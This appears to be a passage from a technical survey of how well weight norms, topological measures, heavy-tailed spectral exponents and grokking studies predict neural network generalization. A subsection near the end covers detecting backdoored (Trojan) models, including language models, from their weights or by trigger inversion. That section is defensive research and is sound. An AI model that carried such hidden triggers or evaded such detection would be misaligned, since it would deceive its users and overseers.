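They also varied the width of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, with three seeds per width. As the network got wider, its test accuracy rose, dipped and rose again, a pattern known as double descent. The dimension based on weight distance also showed double descent, but the generalization gap moved steadily in one direction. The dimension therefore tracked test accuracy rather than the gap it is supposed to bound. Some of these networks never reached 100% training accuracy, so the method's assumption that training has converged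 didn't hold for all of them.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the failures may occur because real training violates the technical assumptions behind the bounds, or because the dependence term is so large that the dimension hardly matters.

### Attempts to repair the topological measures

*Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) addresses a more basic problem with the earlier bounds, which is that they don't cover the experiments researchers used to support them. The bounds apply to continuous or infinitely long paths, but training takes a finite number of steps, and a finite set of points has a fractal dimension of zero.

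They propose measures that work for finite paths. One is the total length of the minimal spanning tree, without the line-fitting step. Another is positive magnitude, which is roughly the number of points that look distinct at a chosen scale. For two points at distance d and scale s, positive magnitude is 2 / (1 + e^(−sd)), which is close to 1 when the points nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart.

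They tested these on image transformers and on graph networks (which process data as connected nodes), with six learning rates and six batch sizes for each. The table gives the granulated tau for the loss-based versions of the old dimension and the tree length:

| Model and data | Dimension, varying learning rate | Dimension, varying batch size | Tree length, varying learning rate | Tree length, varying batch size |
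|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | −0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.28 | −0.26 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

The tree length is clearly better than the dimension, which has the wrong sign for batch size in all four transformer rows. But the two batch-size scores in those rows are exact opposites, as they would be if the tree length always fell and the dimension always rose as the batch size increased. If so, ranking the networks by batch size alone would have scored just as well as the tree length.

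The main comparison includes only topological measures. In an extra experiment with ViT on CIFAR-10, Andreeva and colleagues compared their measures with gradient variance, the measure of gradient noise that Jiang and colleagues had tested, and the two kinds performed very similarly. They say they aimed to show that the shape of the path matters, not to outperform existing measures. The similar performance could also mean that the tree length mostly reflects noise, since noisier updates spread the points further apart.

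Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replaced the dependence term with a stability term that can be estimated, which measures how much the losses along the path change when some training examples are swapped for others. Across eight settings, with five seeds each, the largest gaps on the path were between 4.6 and 12.8 percentage points. The computed bounds were between 48 and 105 points, 8 to 15 times as large as the gaps. Two bounds were above 100 points and so ruled nothing out.

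We can learn little about topology from these numbers because the formula behind them has no topological measure in it. Tuci and colleagues chose this simpler formula, which depends on the number of training steps and the stability term, to save computation. In a separate experiment, they compared tree length with the gap and found that the correlation was weaker with more training data, especially for the graph network. They think this may be because it's harder to reach a minimum of the loss with more data.

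*Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) describes recent fractal measures that take much less computation because they are calculated from small changes to the weights instead of the whole training path.

### Activations, class separation and depth

*Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022) also uses topology, here to describe a network's activations. It treats each unit as a point and places two units close together if their activations are strongly correlated across the training data. It then summarizes how clusters and loops form and disappear as the distance threshold grows. Simple statistics of these summaries predicted the generalization gap about as well as the winning methods from a competition on the same networks. The networks also clustered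 neatly by depth, so some of the predictive power may come from depth, which is known without topology.

Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, directly compared an internal measure with depth. The measure counts jumps in class separability, which is the share of the total spread in a layer's activations that comes from differences between classes. Class separability is closely related to Golwala's ratio. Jithendrakumar counted how often it jumped by more than 5% of its starting value in any of the network's four blocks. The checks came every 5 epochs (passes through the data) during 50 epochs of fine-tuning, so the count can't go much above ten.

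The study covers 75 runs of three image classifiers with 18, 50 and 101 layers. There were ten seeds for each classifier on CIFAR-10 and five on each of the other datasets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and CIFAR-10-C tests networks trained on CIFAR-10 with corrupted images. The table gives ordinary (Pearson) correlations with test accuracy:

| Dataset | Depth | Count of jumps | Count, controlling for number of layers | Count, controlling for architecture as a category |
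|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.93 | −0.84 | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.86 | −0.87 | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | −0.87 | −0.45 | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.11 | −0.24 |

On CIFAR-10, depth alone was a better predictor than the count, which added nothing statistically significant once depth was known. On CIFAR-100, the count was a slightly better predictor than depth. It remained significant after controlling for depth (p = 0.007), but not when Jithendrakumar treated the three architectures as separate categories, which removes all differences between them.

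The two controls seem to disagree because controlling for the number of layers assumes that each extra layer has the same effect, which isn't true here. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 7.6 points from 18 to 50 layers but by only 2.9 from 50 to 101, while the average count rose from 0.8 to 7.8 and then stayed there. After controlling for the number of layers, the count may still predict accuracy because both change less beyond 50 layers, without helping to distinguish networks with the same architecture. With only five seeds per architecture, though, the study could easily miss a modest relationship between count and accuracy within an architecture.

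On TinyImageNet, depth was again a strong predictor, but the jump count was not. Even the 18-layer networks averaged 6.6 jumps, so the count no longer separated the architectures well. The difference between training and test accuracy had a correlation of −1.00 with test accuracy, but only because every network fit its training data almost completely. On CIFAR-10-C, none of the seven predictors had a correlation stronger than 0.44. The corruption appears only in the test images, so a signal from training on clean images may carry little information about a network's accuracy on corrupted ones.

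Jithendrakumar didn't test the weight norm, sharpness or other measures that need the weights or activations, because the saved records contained only summary results. The strong effect of depth may be specific to this set-up, in which the deepest network was 11 points less accurate than the shallowest on CIFAR-10.

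## Weight statistics and spectral shape as predictors of accuracy and tampering

The measures in the previous section need a record of training or the network's activations on real data, but someone who downloads a trained model often has only the weights. Two lines of research try to predict accuracy from the weights alone, one using simple statistics and the other using the shape of each layer's distribution of singular values.

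### Accuracy from simple statistics

Unterthiner and colleagues took the first approach in 2020. They trained about 30,000 small image classifiers on each of four datasets, choosing the training settings at random for each one. Every classifier had 4,970 weights and biases. A second model, made of boosted decision trees (each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it), then learned to predict test accuracy from half of the classifiers, and they tested it on the other half. Its R-squared depended on what the trees received as input:

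| Input | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 56 layer statistics | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights and biases | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 8 L2 norms (weights and biases of each layer) | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| 7 statistics for the whole network | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Learning rate alone | 0.015 | 0.034 |

The 56 layer statistics did best on all four datasets, even though the full list of weights contains the same information and more. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest this is because calculating a percentile means sorting the weights, which the trees probably can't learn to do, and because a predictor with fewer inputs needs fewer examples. The eight norms did slightly worse than the full list on three of the datasets and equally well on the fourth, so the norms of the individual layers capture most of the predictable variation in accuracy.

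Part of the task was easy because many of the classifiers had barely learned anything. On CIFAR-10, the most common accuracy was around 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, the largest bias in the last layer was enough to separate the failures from the rest. It was below 0.1 in the failures and above 0.1 in all the others.

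The predictor also worked on networks unlike those it was trained on, though less well. Trained on one dataset, it ranked classifiers from another with a tau between 0.60 and 0.80. Unterthiner and colleagues then used it to rank 216 much larger networks, which could overfit. The tau with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three network widths. Ranking the same networks by training accuracy gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64, so this simple baseline was clearly better when the training data was available.

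Later methods that learn from the full weights can improve on layer statistics if they account for the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Swapping two units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. Layer statistics don't depend on this order, but they discard most of the detail in the weights. The work on backdoors described below keeps every weight and removes the arbitrary order by sorting.

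### Power laws in the weights

The second approach comes from Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization. They argue that training builds correlations into a weight matrix W, and that these appear as a tail of unusually large eigenvalues of WᵀW. These eigenvalues are the squares of W's singular values.

The theory describes the tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues at size λ is proportional to λ^(−α). Doubling λ divides the density by 2^α, which is 4 when alpha is 2 and 64 when it is 6. A smaller alpha therefore means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. The procedure for measuring alpha, as Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, describe it, is roughly:

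1. Calculate the eigenvalues for one layer.
2. Choose a starting point, λ_min, and ignore all smaller eigenvalues.
3. Estimate alpha from the n eigenvalues that remain: α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ_min).
4. Try other starting points, and keep the one where the fitted curve is closest to the actual distribution.
5. Repeat for the other layers and take the average.

Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher automates these steps. Its users usually treat an alpha between 2 and 6 as healthy. A lower alpha is supposed to indicate that a layer has overfit, and a higher one that it has learned too little. The upper limit varies, and Preen and Smith (2026) put it at 4 in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*.

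An advantage of alpha over the weight norm is that multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't change it, because the formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues. But the estimate is sensitive to where the power-law fit starts, and not every layer follows a power law. Martin and Mahoney leave layers with an alpha of 8 or more out of the average because they consider the fit poor or the matrix close to random. This also removes some layers that would count as undertrained under the theory.

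### Scale, shape and Simpson's paradox

Martin and Mahoney tested alpha on about 150 image classifiers from a 2020 contest on predicting generalization. There were 96 trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 on house numbers, in groups that each had a fixed depth. They distinguish measures of *scale*, such as norms, from measures of *shape*, such as alpha. These are the average results within the groups, where a negative tau means that a lower value goes with higher test accuracy:

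| Measure | CIFAR-10, R-squared | CIFAR-10, tau | House numbers, R-squared | House numbers, tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Log L2 norm | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | −0.57 |
| Alpha | 0.55 | −0.41 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| Error of the power-law fit | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.71 | −0.66 |
| Alpha × log spectral norm | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.47 | −0.53 |

Alpha was the most consistent measure. A lower alpha went with higher accuracy in all ten groups, as the theory predicts. It also did better than training accuracy, which had an average R-squared of 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on house numbers. A larger spectral norm also went with higher accuracy in every group, which is the opposite of the predicted direction.

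Norms were competitive with alpha. On CIFAR-10, the spectral norm had a stronger rank correlation than alpha in absolute value. On house numbers, the L2 norm came close to alpha, and the error of the power-law fit did better than alpha. This last result is awkward for the theory, because the quality of the fit was a better predictor than the fitted exponent.

When Martin and Mahoney pooled the house-number groups, the trends for alpha and the spectral norm both reversed. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, two shallow networks might have alphas of 3 and 4 and accuracies of 90% and 88%, while two deep networks have alphas of 5 and 6 and accuracies of 95% and 93%. At each depth, the lower alpha goes with the higher accuracy. But the deep networks have higher alphas and higher accuracies than the shallow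 ones, so across all four networks a higher alpha tends to go with higher accuracy.

Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale tracks large changes in architecture, such as depth, while shape tracks the effects of settings such as dropout and batch size. This fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose spectral-norm bound was informative mostly because it varied with depth. A single correlation across networks of different depths is therefore weak evidence about either kind of measure.

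Their earlier work multiplied alpha by the log spectral norm. They think this product did well on hundreds of public models because it corrects for the paradox. On the house-number networks, the reversal did disappear. On CIFAR-10, however, the product was almost useless within groups of equal depth, with an average R-squared of 0.09.

### A collapse long after grokking

If alpha reflects how well a network has learned, it should change when the network gets worse. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, tested this by training two standard grokking models for much longer than usual. One was a three-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images without weight decay, for up to ten million steps. The other was a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Both grokked and then lost much of their test accuracy while training accuracy stayed at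 100%, a pattern Prakash and Martin call *anti-grokking*.

They mainly detect it with what they call correlation traps, and use alpha as a secondary signal. To look for a trap, WeightWatcher randomly shuffles all the entries in a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in how they are arranged. Random matrix theory predicts an upper limit for the eigenvalues of such a matrix, and a trap is an eigenvalue far above that limit.

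The table gives averages for each phase. The MNIST results come from a version of the experiment with smaller starting weights, for which Prakash and Martin also list the weight norm:

| Task and quantity | Before grokking | After grokking | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test accuracy | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| MNIST, alpha | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
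| MNIST, weight norm | 17.5 | 16.8 | 27.6 |
| Addition, test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition, alpha | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Addition, traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Prakash and Martin say that the weight norm and three other measures fail to identify the collapse. Their figures don't fully support this for the norm, which hardly changed during grokking and then rose by about 65%. Their objection is stronger for their main MNIST experiment, where the norm rose throughout training and so gave no distinct signal. They also say that test accuracy fell back to chance, but it remained far above chance in both tasks (chance is 10% for MNIST and under 1% for addition).

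On MNIST, alpha fell below 2, a sign of overfitting according to the theory. On addition, it rose to 3.9, which is well inside the healthy range and close to its value before grokking, so alpha alone would not have revealed a problem. Prakash and Martin attribute the rise to traps distorting the power-law fit and warn that alpha may be unreliable at this stage.

The traps are a better signal, since neither task had any before the collapse. But they also appeared when Prakash and Martin trained the MNIST network with weight decay, and in that case test accuracy fell only slightly. It is also unclear whether either signal gives a useful warning, because the traps appeared as the collapse began and alpha dropped below 2 just after accuracy fell.

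The traps may also simply be detecting unusually large weights. Shuffling a matrix keeps its values but destroys the correlations between them, so a trap that remains after shuffling must come from the values. Prakash and Martin prove that a single sufficiently large weight is enough to produce one. After the collapse, the first layer of their MNIST network had weights as extreme as −14.8 and 5.7, far outside the earlier range. The largest and smallest weights in each layer might therefore be just as good a warning sign, and both are among the 56 statistics that Unterthiner and colleagues used. Prakash and Martin didn't test this baseline.

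### Resetting layers that a network doesn't need

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) argue in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that alpha and similar measures have no real connection with performance. They change a network's weights without changing the function it computes, then check whether the measures also stay the same.

The analysis starts with a theorem about measures that depend on scale. It uses the familiar rescaling of a two-layer ReLU network by a factor b, which multiplies the first layer's eigenvalues by b² and divides the second's by b². The choice of b can make a layer's spectral norm, L2 norm or weighted alpha larger or smaller than any given value. Rescaling doesn't change alpha itself, because alpha depends only on ratios of eigenvalues.

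They also claim, wrongly for two of the measures, that averaging over the layers makes no difference. If the largest eigenvalues of the two layers are 4 and 9, then b = 10 changes them to 400 and 0.09. Their product is still 36, so the average of their logarithms doesn't change. The average log L2 norm doesn't change either. The average product of alpha and the log spectral norm does change, unless both layers have the same alpha.

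To test alpha, they used the fact that trained networks often have layers that are barely necessary. *Re-initializing* a layer means returning it to its weights from before training, while *re-randomizing* it means drawing new random weights. They did both, one layer at a time, to 100 fully connected networks trained on MNIST. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and each layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8.

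Re-initializing the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and left about 96% of the network's predictions unchanged, but alpha varied widely and was often far above 6. Re-randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to roughly chance level, yet alpha in the affected layer stayed around 5 in a noticeable share of these networks. The distribution of alpha was similar after both changes, despite their very different effects on accuracy.

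They found similar results in larger models when they re-randomized each layer ten times. The rank correlation (rho) between the layer's alpha and the model's accuracy was 0.006 for a 34-layer image classifier, −0.036 for an image transformer, and −0.038 and −0.134 for two sizes of the language model GPT-2.

The largest model's behaviour wasn't really preserved, though. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally predicted 47.7% of words correctly. Re-initializing one layer reduced this to between 33% and 43% on average, depending on the type of layer. Alpha also got worse, rising from an average of 4.8 to more than 20.

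A high alpha is arguably correct for a re-initialized layer, because that layer really is untrained. This makes alpha reasonable as a description of single layers, but it doesn't support using alpha to predict a whole network's accuracy, because the network can do well whether or not the layer is trained.

Untrained layers can also look healthy, with an alpha between 2 and 6. Out of 10,000 random layers of the size used in the MNIST networks, 17% fell in this range. The share was 8% for random layers the size of one in the image transformer and 6% for those the size of one in the 34-layer classifier. The random MNIST layers had an average alpha of 11, far above that of the trained ones. Alpha therefore helps distinguish trained layers from untrained ones, but this is much easier than predicting which of two trained networks generalizes better.

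In the most direct test, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed alpha during training by holding each layer's singular values constant and training only the directions in which the weight matrix stretches its input. They trained ten networks for each of three ranges of alpha: 2 to 6, 10 to 12, and 18 to 20. Accuracy was about 90% in all three, so an alpha in the healthy range gave no advantage. Fixing the singular values lowered accuracy by several points compared with normal training.

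They think trained networks usually end up with an alpha between 2 and 6 partly because of how people initialize them. Networks that started with an alpha above 6 learned to generalize, and their alpha fell towards the healthy range as they learned. Networks that started with an alpha between 1 and 3 failed to generalize and stayed in that range, although values from 2 to 3 are supposedly healthy.

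Six other measures, including stable rank (the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest), gave the same overall result as alpha. Correlation traps were not among them, so the main evidence for anti-grokking is unaffected. Prakash and Martin had already conceded that an alpha near 2 doesn't guarantee good generalization and that some well-trained models have layers with much higher alphas.

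The best theoretical case for spectral measures appeared a month before this criticism. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, a group that includes Mahoney, derive a score from the marginal likelihood, which measures how well a statistical model accounts for its training data. Their score needs only the weights of the final layer:

score = λ‖W‖² / 2m − log det(WᵀW) / 2m + ½ log(2π/λ)

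Here m is the number of outputs, and the constant λ sets how strongly the score penalizes large weights. A lower score should mean a better model. The first term is the squared weight norm of the final layer, so the score combines scale and shape. With the λ that minimizes the score, the overall scale cancels out, and the score depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. For eigenvalues of 1, 4 and 16, this ratio is 7/4, or 1.75.

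Wilson and colleagues report that the score predicts quality among image classifiers and within two families of language models. The score uses only the last layer, so resetting a middle layer can't affect it. But its derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, and they note that large language models usually don't. Rescaling can also change the score, as it can alpha, without changing the network's outputs. In a ReLU network, for example, scaling hidden units by different amounts and correcting for this in the final layer can change the ratio of the means.

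### Signs of leaks and backdoors

Weight measures may be more useful for questions other than accuracy. Preen and Smith studied attacks that try to work out whether a particular record was in a network's training data. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of numerical tables. Stable rank correlated more strongly with the attacks' overall success than did the generalization gap, the usual easily computed indicator of this risk.

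Another use is finding backdoors, also called Trojans. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, and then does what the attacker wants. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme, TrojAI, in which teams received sets of clean and poisoned models and had to classify new ones.

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether weight norms can identify poisoned models, which might have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. On image classifiers from the programme's eleventh round, a detector using the average layer norm had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) given each layer's norm separately reached 0.64. The individual norms therefore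 contained some information, as they did for the small classifiers of Unterthiner and colleagues, but not enough to detect poisoning reliably.

Their own method is still simple, and never runs the model:

1. Collect clean and poisoned models with the same architecture.
2. If all of them started from the same pretrained model, subtract its weights.
3. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation.
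4. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from poisoned models, and then the 1,000 most informative weights.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which adds up the weights with learned coefficients and converts the total into a probability.

The results below are AUC scores. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

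| TrojAI round | Task | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The linear classifier matched or beat the best competitor in three of the six rounds, even though Huster and colleagues used the same method every time and the other teams generally adapted theirs to each round. In Round 13, the test models had different triggers from the training models, and the classifier did little better than chance. The only method to score above 0.8 in that round used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Trigger inversion depends less on the new backdoor resembling old ones.

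In the separate 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, every model started from random weights, so hidden units had no common order across models. The linear classifier's AUC on the four tasks was 0.54, 0.71, 1.00 and 0.44. Huster and colleagues then sorted the values within each block of weights, which amounts to taking thousands of percentiles instead of the five that Unterthiner and colleagues used. The AUCs rose to 0.87, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90.

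Sorting can hurt when models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because their units are already in a similar order and sorting discards that information. For the three architectures in Round 11, sorting reduced the AUC from 0.96–1.00 to 0.80–0.94 in one set of tests, though the sorted version still scored 0.99 on the public leaderboard. The main TrojAI results above are for unsorted weights.

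The method's biggest practical limitation is that it needs about 50 labeled models of the same architecture. Round 9 had only about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. With more models, the average AUC was 0.77. Sorting can reduce the number needed. For small networks trained from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, 20 models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. Sorted classifiers trained on one type of trigger also scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on another, so they don't always fail on a new type of trigger.

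IARPA's final report on the programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available, but that the traces of a backdoor in large, complex models are too faint to detect statistically. Trigger inversion takes much more computation, but the report calls it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. The report considers the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, partly because there are too many possible text inputs to search for a trigger.

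## Grokking: what the weight norm controls and what circuit analysis explains

Statistics of trained weights can predict accuracy without showing whether the size of the weights affects it. Grokking is a better setting for studying this because researchers have changed the weight norm directly during training and have also worked out the circuit that small networks learn.

### The circuit for modular addition

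The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 treat numbers as positions on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn automatically gives the remainder. The network does this in four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input number into a list of values, supplies the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b.
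2. The attention heads and the layer after them combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.
4. The network adds these scores over several frequencies, and its answer is the c with the highest total.

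One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and networks with four other random seeds each used three or four different ones.

The evidence for this circuit is unusually good. A weighted sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the main network's outputs. Removing the key frequencies made the network perform worse than random guessing, while removing all the other frequencies lowered its loss by 70%.

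### Two progress measures and three phases

Nanda and colleagues turned these removals into two progress measures. To compute either one, they first run a partly trained network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and use a Fourier transform to write its outputs as a sum of waves.

To calculate the restricted loss, they keep only the constant term and the waves that the circuit produces at the key frequencies. This loss falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. To calculate the excluded loss, they remove only the key frequencies and use the training examples. This raises the loss of a network that relies on the circuit but hardly affects one that memorizes, because memorized answers are spread over many frequencies.

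The two measures divide the main network's training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The generalizing circuit forms over thousands of epochs with no visible sign of it in the test loss. Test performance improves suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized answers.

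Nanda and colleagues found that the weight norm's curve also bends at each of these phases. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which they took as a sign that weight decay drives the process. When they trained a network without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit didn't form.

Neither progress measure could have forecast the jump in these runs, because both depend on the key frequencies, which differ between seeds and which Nanda and colleagues identified from the fully trained network. All five runs had memorized the training data by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

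### The norm as the cause of the delay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain the delay through the weight norm. They trained networks while rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm fixed, then plotted the final losses against the norm. The training loss is L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a moderate norm.

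A network that starts with a large norm quickly fits the training data and then has almost no gradient left to follow. Only weight decay still moves it, by shrinking the weights at a steady rate. If the starting norm is w₀, the norm at which the network generalizes is w_c and the strength of weight decay is γ, then:

time to generalize ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. For a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude.

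Liu and colleagues also induced grokking where it doesn't normally occur, by using small training sets and enlarging the starting weights. They multiplied the weights by six for a network that classified film reviews and by three for one that predicted a property of molecules. Both networks then generalized late, as did one trained on 1,000 MNIST images, although most of these jumps in performance were less dramatic than in modular addition. Conversely, holding the weight norm of the modular-addition transformer at 0.8 times its usual starting value almost eliminated grokking, and training and test accuracy rose together.

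This account must also cover what the network has learned, because modular addition shows grokking even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents numbers. For addition modulo p, the later layers need large weights to learn roughly p² separate cases when the representation is poor, but they have only about p cases to learn when it is good.

### Circuit efficiency

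*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) connects the two accounts through a circuit's efficiency, defined as the size of the output it produces for a given weight norm. Larger outputs lower the loss, but weight decay penalizes the larger weights needed to produce them. Training therefore gradually strengthens an efficient circuit at the expense of an inefficient one. Grokking happens when the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but takes longer to learn.

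Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. Memorizing each extra example requires a larger weight norm, while the addition circuit handles new examples without any increase. Memorization should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed a larger norm to produce the same outputs as the dataset grew, while networks that relied almost entirely on the addition circuit did not. Results varied a lot between seeds, though, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones.

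The theory predicted, surprisingly, that a network should lose its ability to generalize if it continues training on a small enough part of the data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and then on subsets of different sizes. Below a critical size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call *ungrokking*. Weaker weight decay makes grokking slower, but the results for different strengths were almost the same, so in this experiment the strength didn't affect which solution the networks learned.

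Liu and colleagues argue that a smaller norm allows the network to generalize, whereas Varma and colleagues argue that the network finds an efficient circuit, which then allows weight decay to reduce the norm without raising the loss. The norm should fall around the time of grokking in either case, so observing the fall can't show whether a smaller norm causes generalization.

### Holding the norm fixed

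Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tried to settle it with an intervention. Their main experiment used a two-layer network without normalization layers, trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59. They count a network as having grokked when its test accuracy first reaches 90%. The procedure was:

1. Train networks freely and record the norm at grokking, which was about 55.
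2. Start again with the same initial weights and the same training examples.
3. Once a network has memorized the training data but before it groks, begin rescaling all its weights after every update, so that the norm stays at a chosen multiple of 55.
4. Train for up to 30,000 steps and record when the network groks.

In free training, the weight norm at grokking varied little with training set size or learning rate, but it did vary with weight decay and the modulus. It stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training set varied from 30% to 65% of the pairs. With stronger weight decay, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold but the norm by less than 1%. The norm was about 49, 55 and 63 for weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97.

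These results look like a threshold that the norm has to cross, but the intervention showed that there isn't one. Networks grokked at every norm at which Truong and colleagues held them, only at very different times. The table gives the median number of steps over 16 seeds:

| Held norm, relative to free training | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
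| 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

At the lowest learning rate, raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 made grokking take about 19 times as long. Truong and colleagues report that an eightfold change in learning rate changes the grokking time about twofold, though in their table the effect ranges from 1.7-fold at the highest norm to 3.2-fold at a norm of 1.00.

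The 1.30 row also shows that short experiments can mislead. At the lowest learning rate, none of the networks in that row grokked within 20,000 steps, so a researcher who stopped training then would have wrongly concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

### The delay law

The time to grok grows roughly exponentially with the held norm:

steps to grokking ∝ e^(αρ)

Here ρ is the norm at which the weights are held, divided by their norm when grokking occurs in free training. Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 seeds at each of four moduli from 41 to 71. A single exponent, α ≈ 7.5, fit all four moduli with an R-squared of 0.996.

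If the held norm rises by 10%, from ρ = 1.0 to ρ = 1.1, the time grows by a factor of e^(7.5 × 0.1) = e^0.75, or about 2.1. A network that took 4,077 steps would take about 8,600. A 20% rise multiplies the time by about 4.5.

The R-squared is less impressive than it looks, because the fit estimates five numbers (one exponent and a separate starting level for each modulus) from only 12 medians (three norm levels at four moduli). A finer experiment at modulus 59 is more convincing. Grokking times varied 30-fold over nine norm levels from 0.85 to 1.25, and the fit gave an exponent of 7.6 with an R-squared of 0.994. The exponent seems to depend on the learning rate, though. The medians in the table give about 7.3 at the lowest rate and around 9 at the other three.

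The law also breaks down at both ends of the range of ρ. At ρ = 1.30, networks grokked in about 70% of the predicted time at modulus 59 and 40% at modulus 41. At modulus 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 memorized the data but didn't grok within the available steps, perhaps because such a small norm can barely support the solution.

### Checks on the intervention

In one of several controls, Truong and colleagues found that networks held at ρ = 1.00 grokked at about the same time as freely trained ones. This suggests that the repeated rescaling did not cause the delay by itself.

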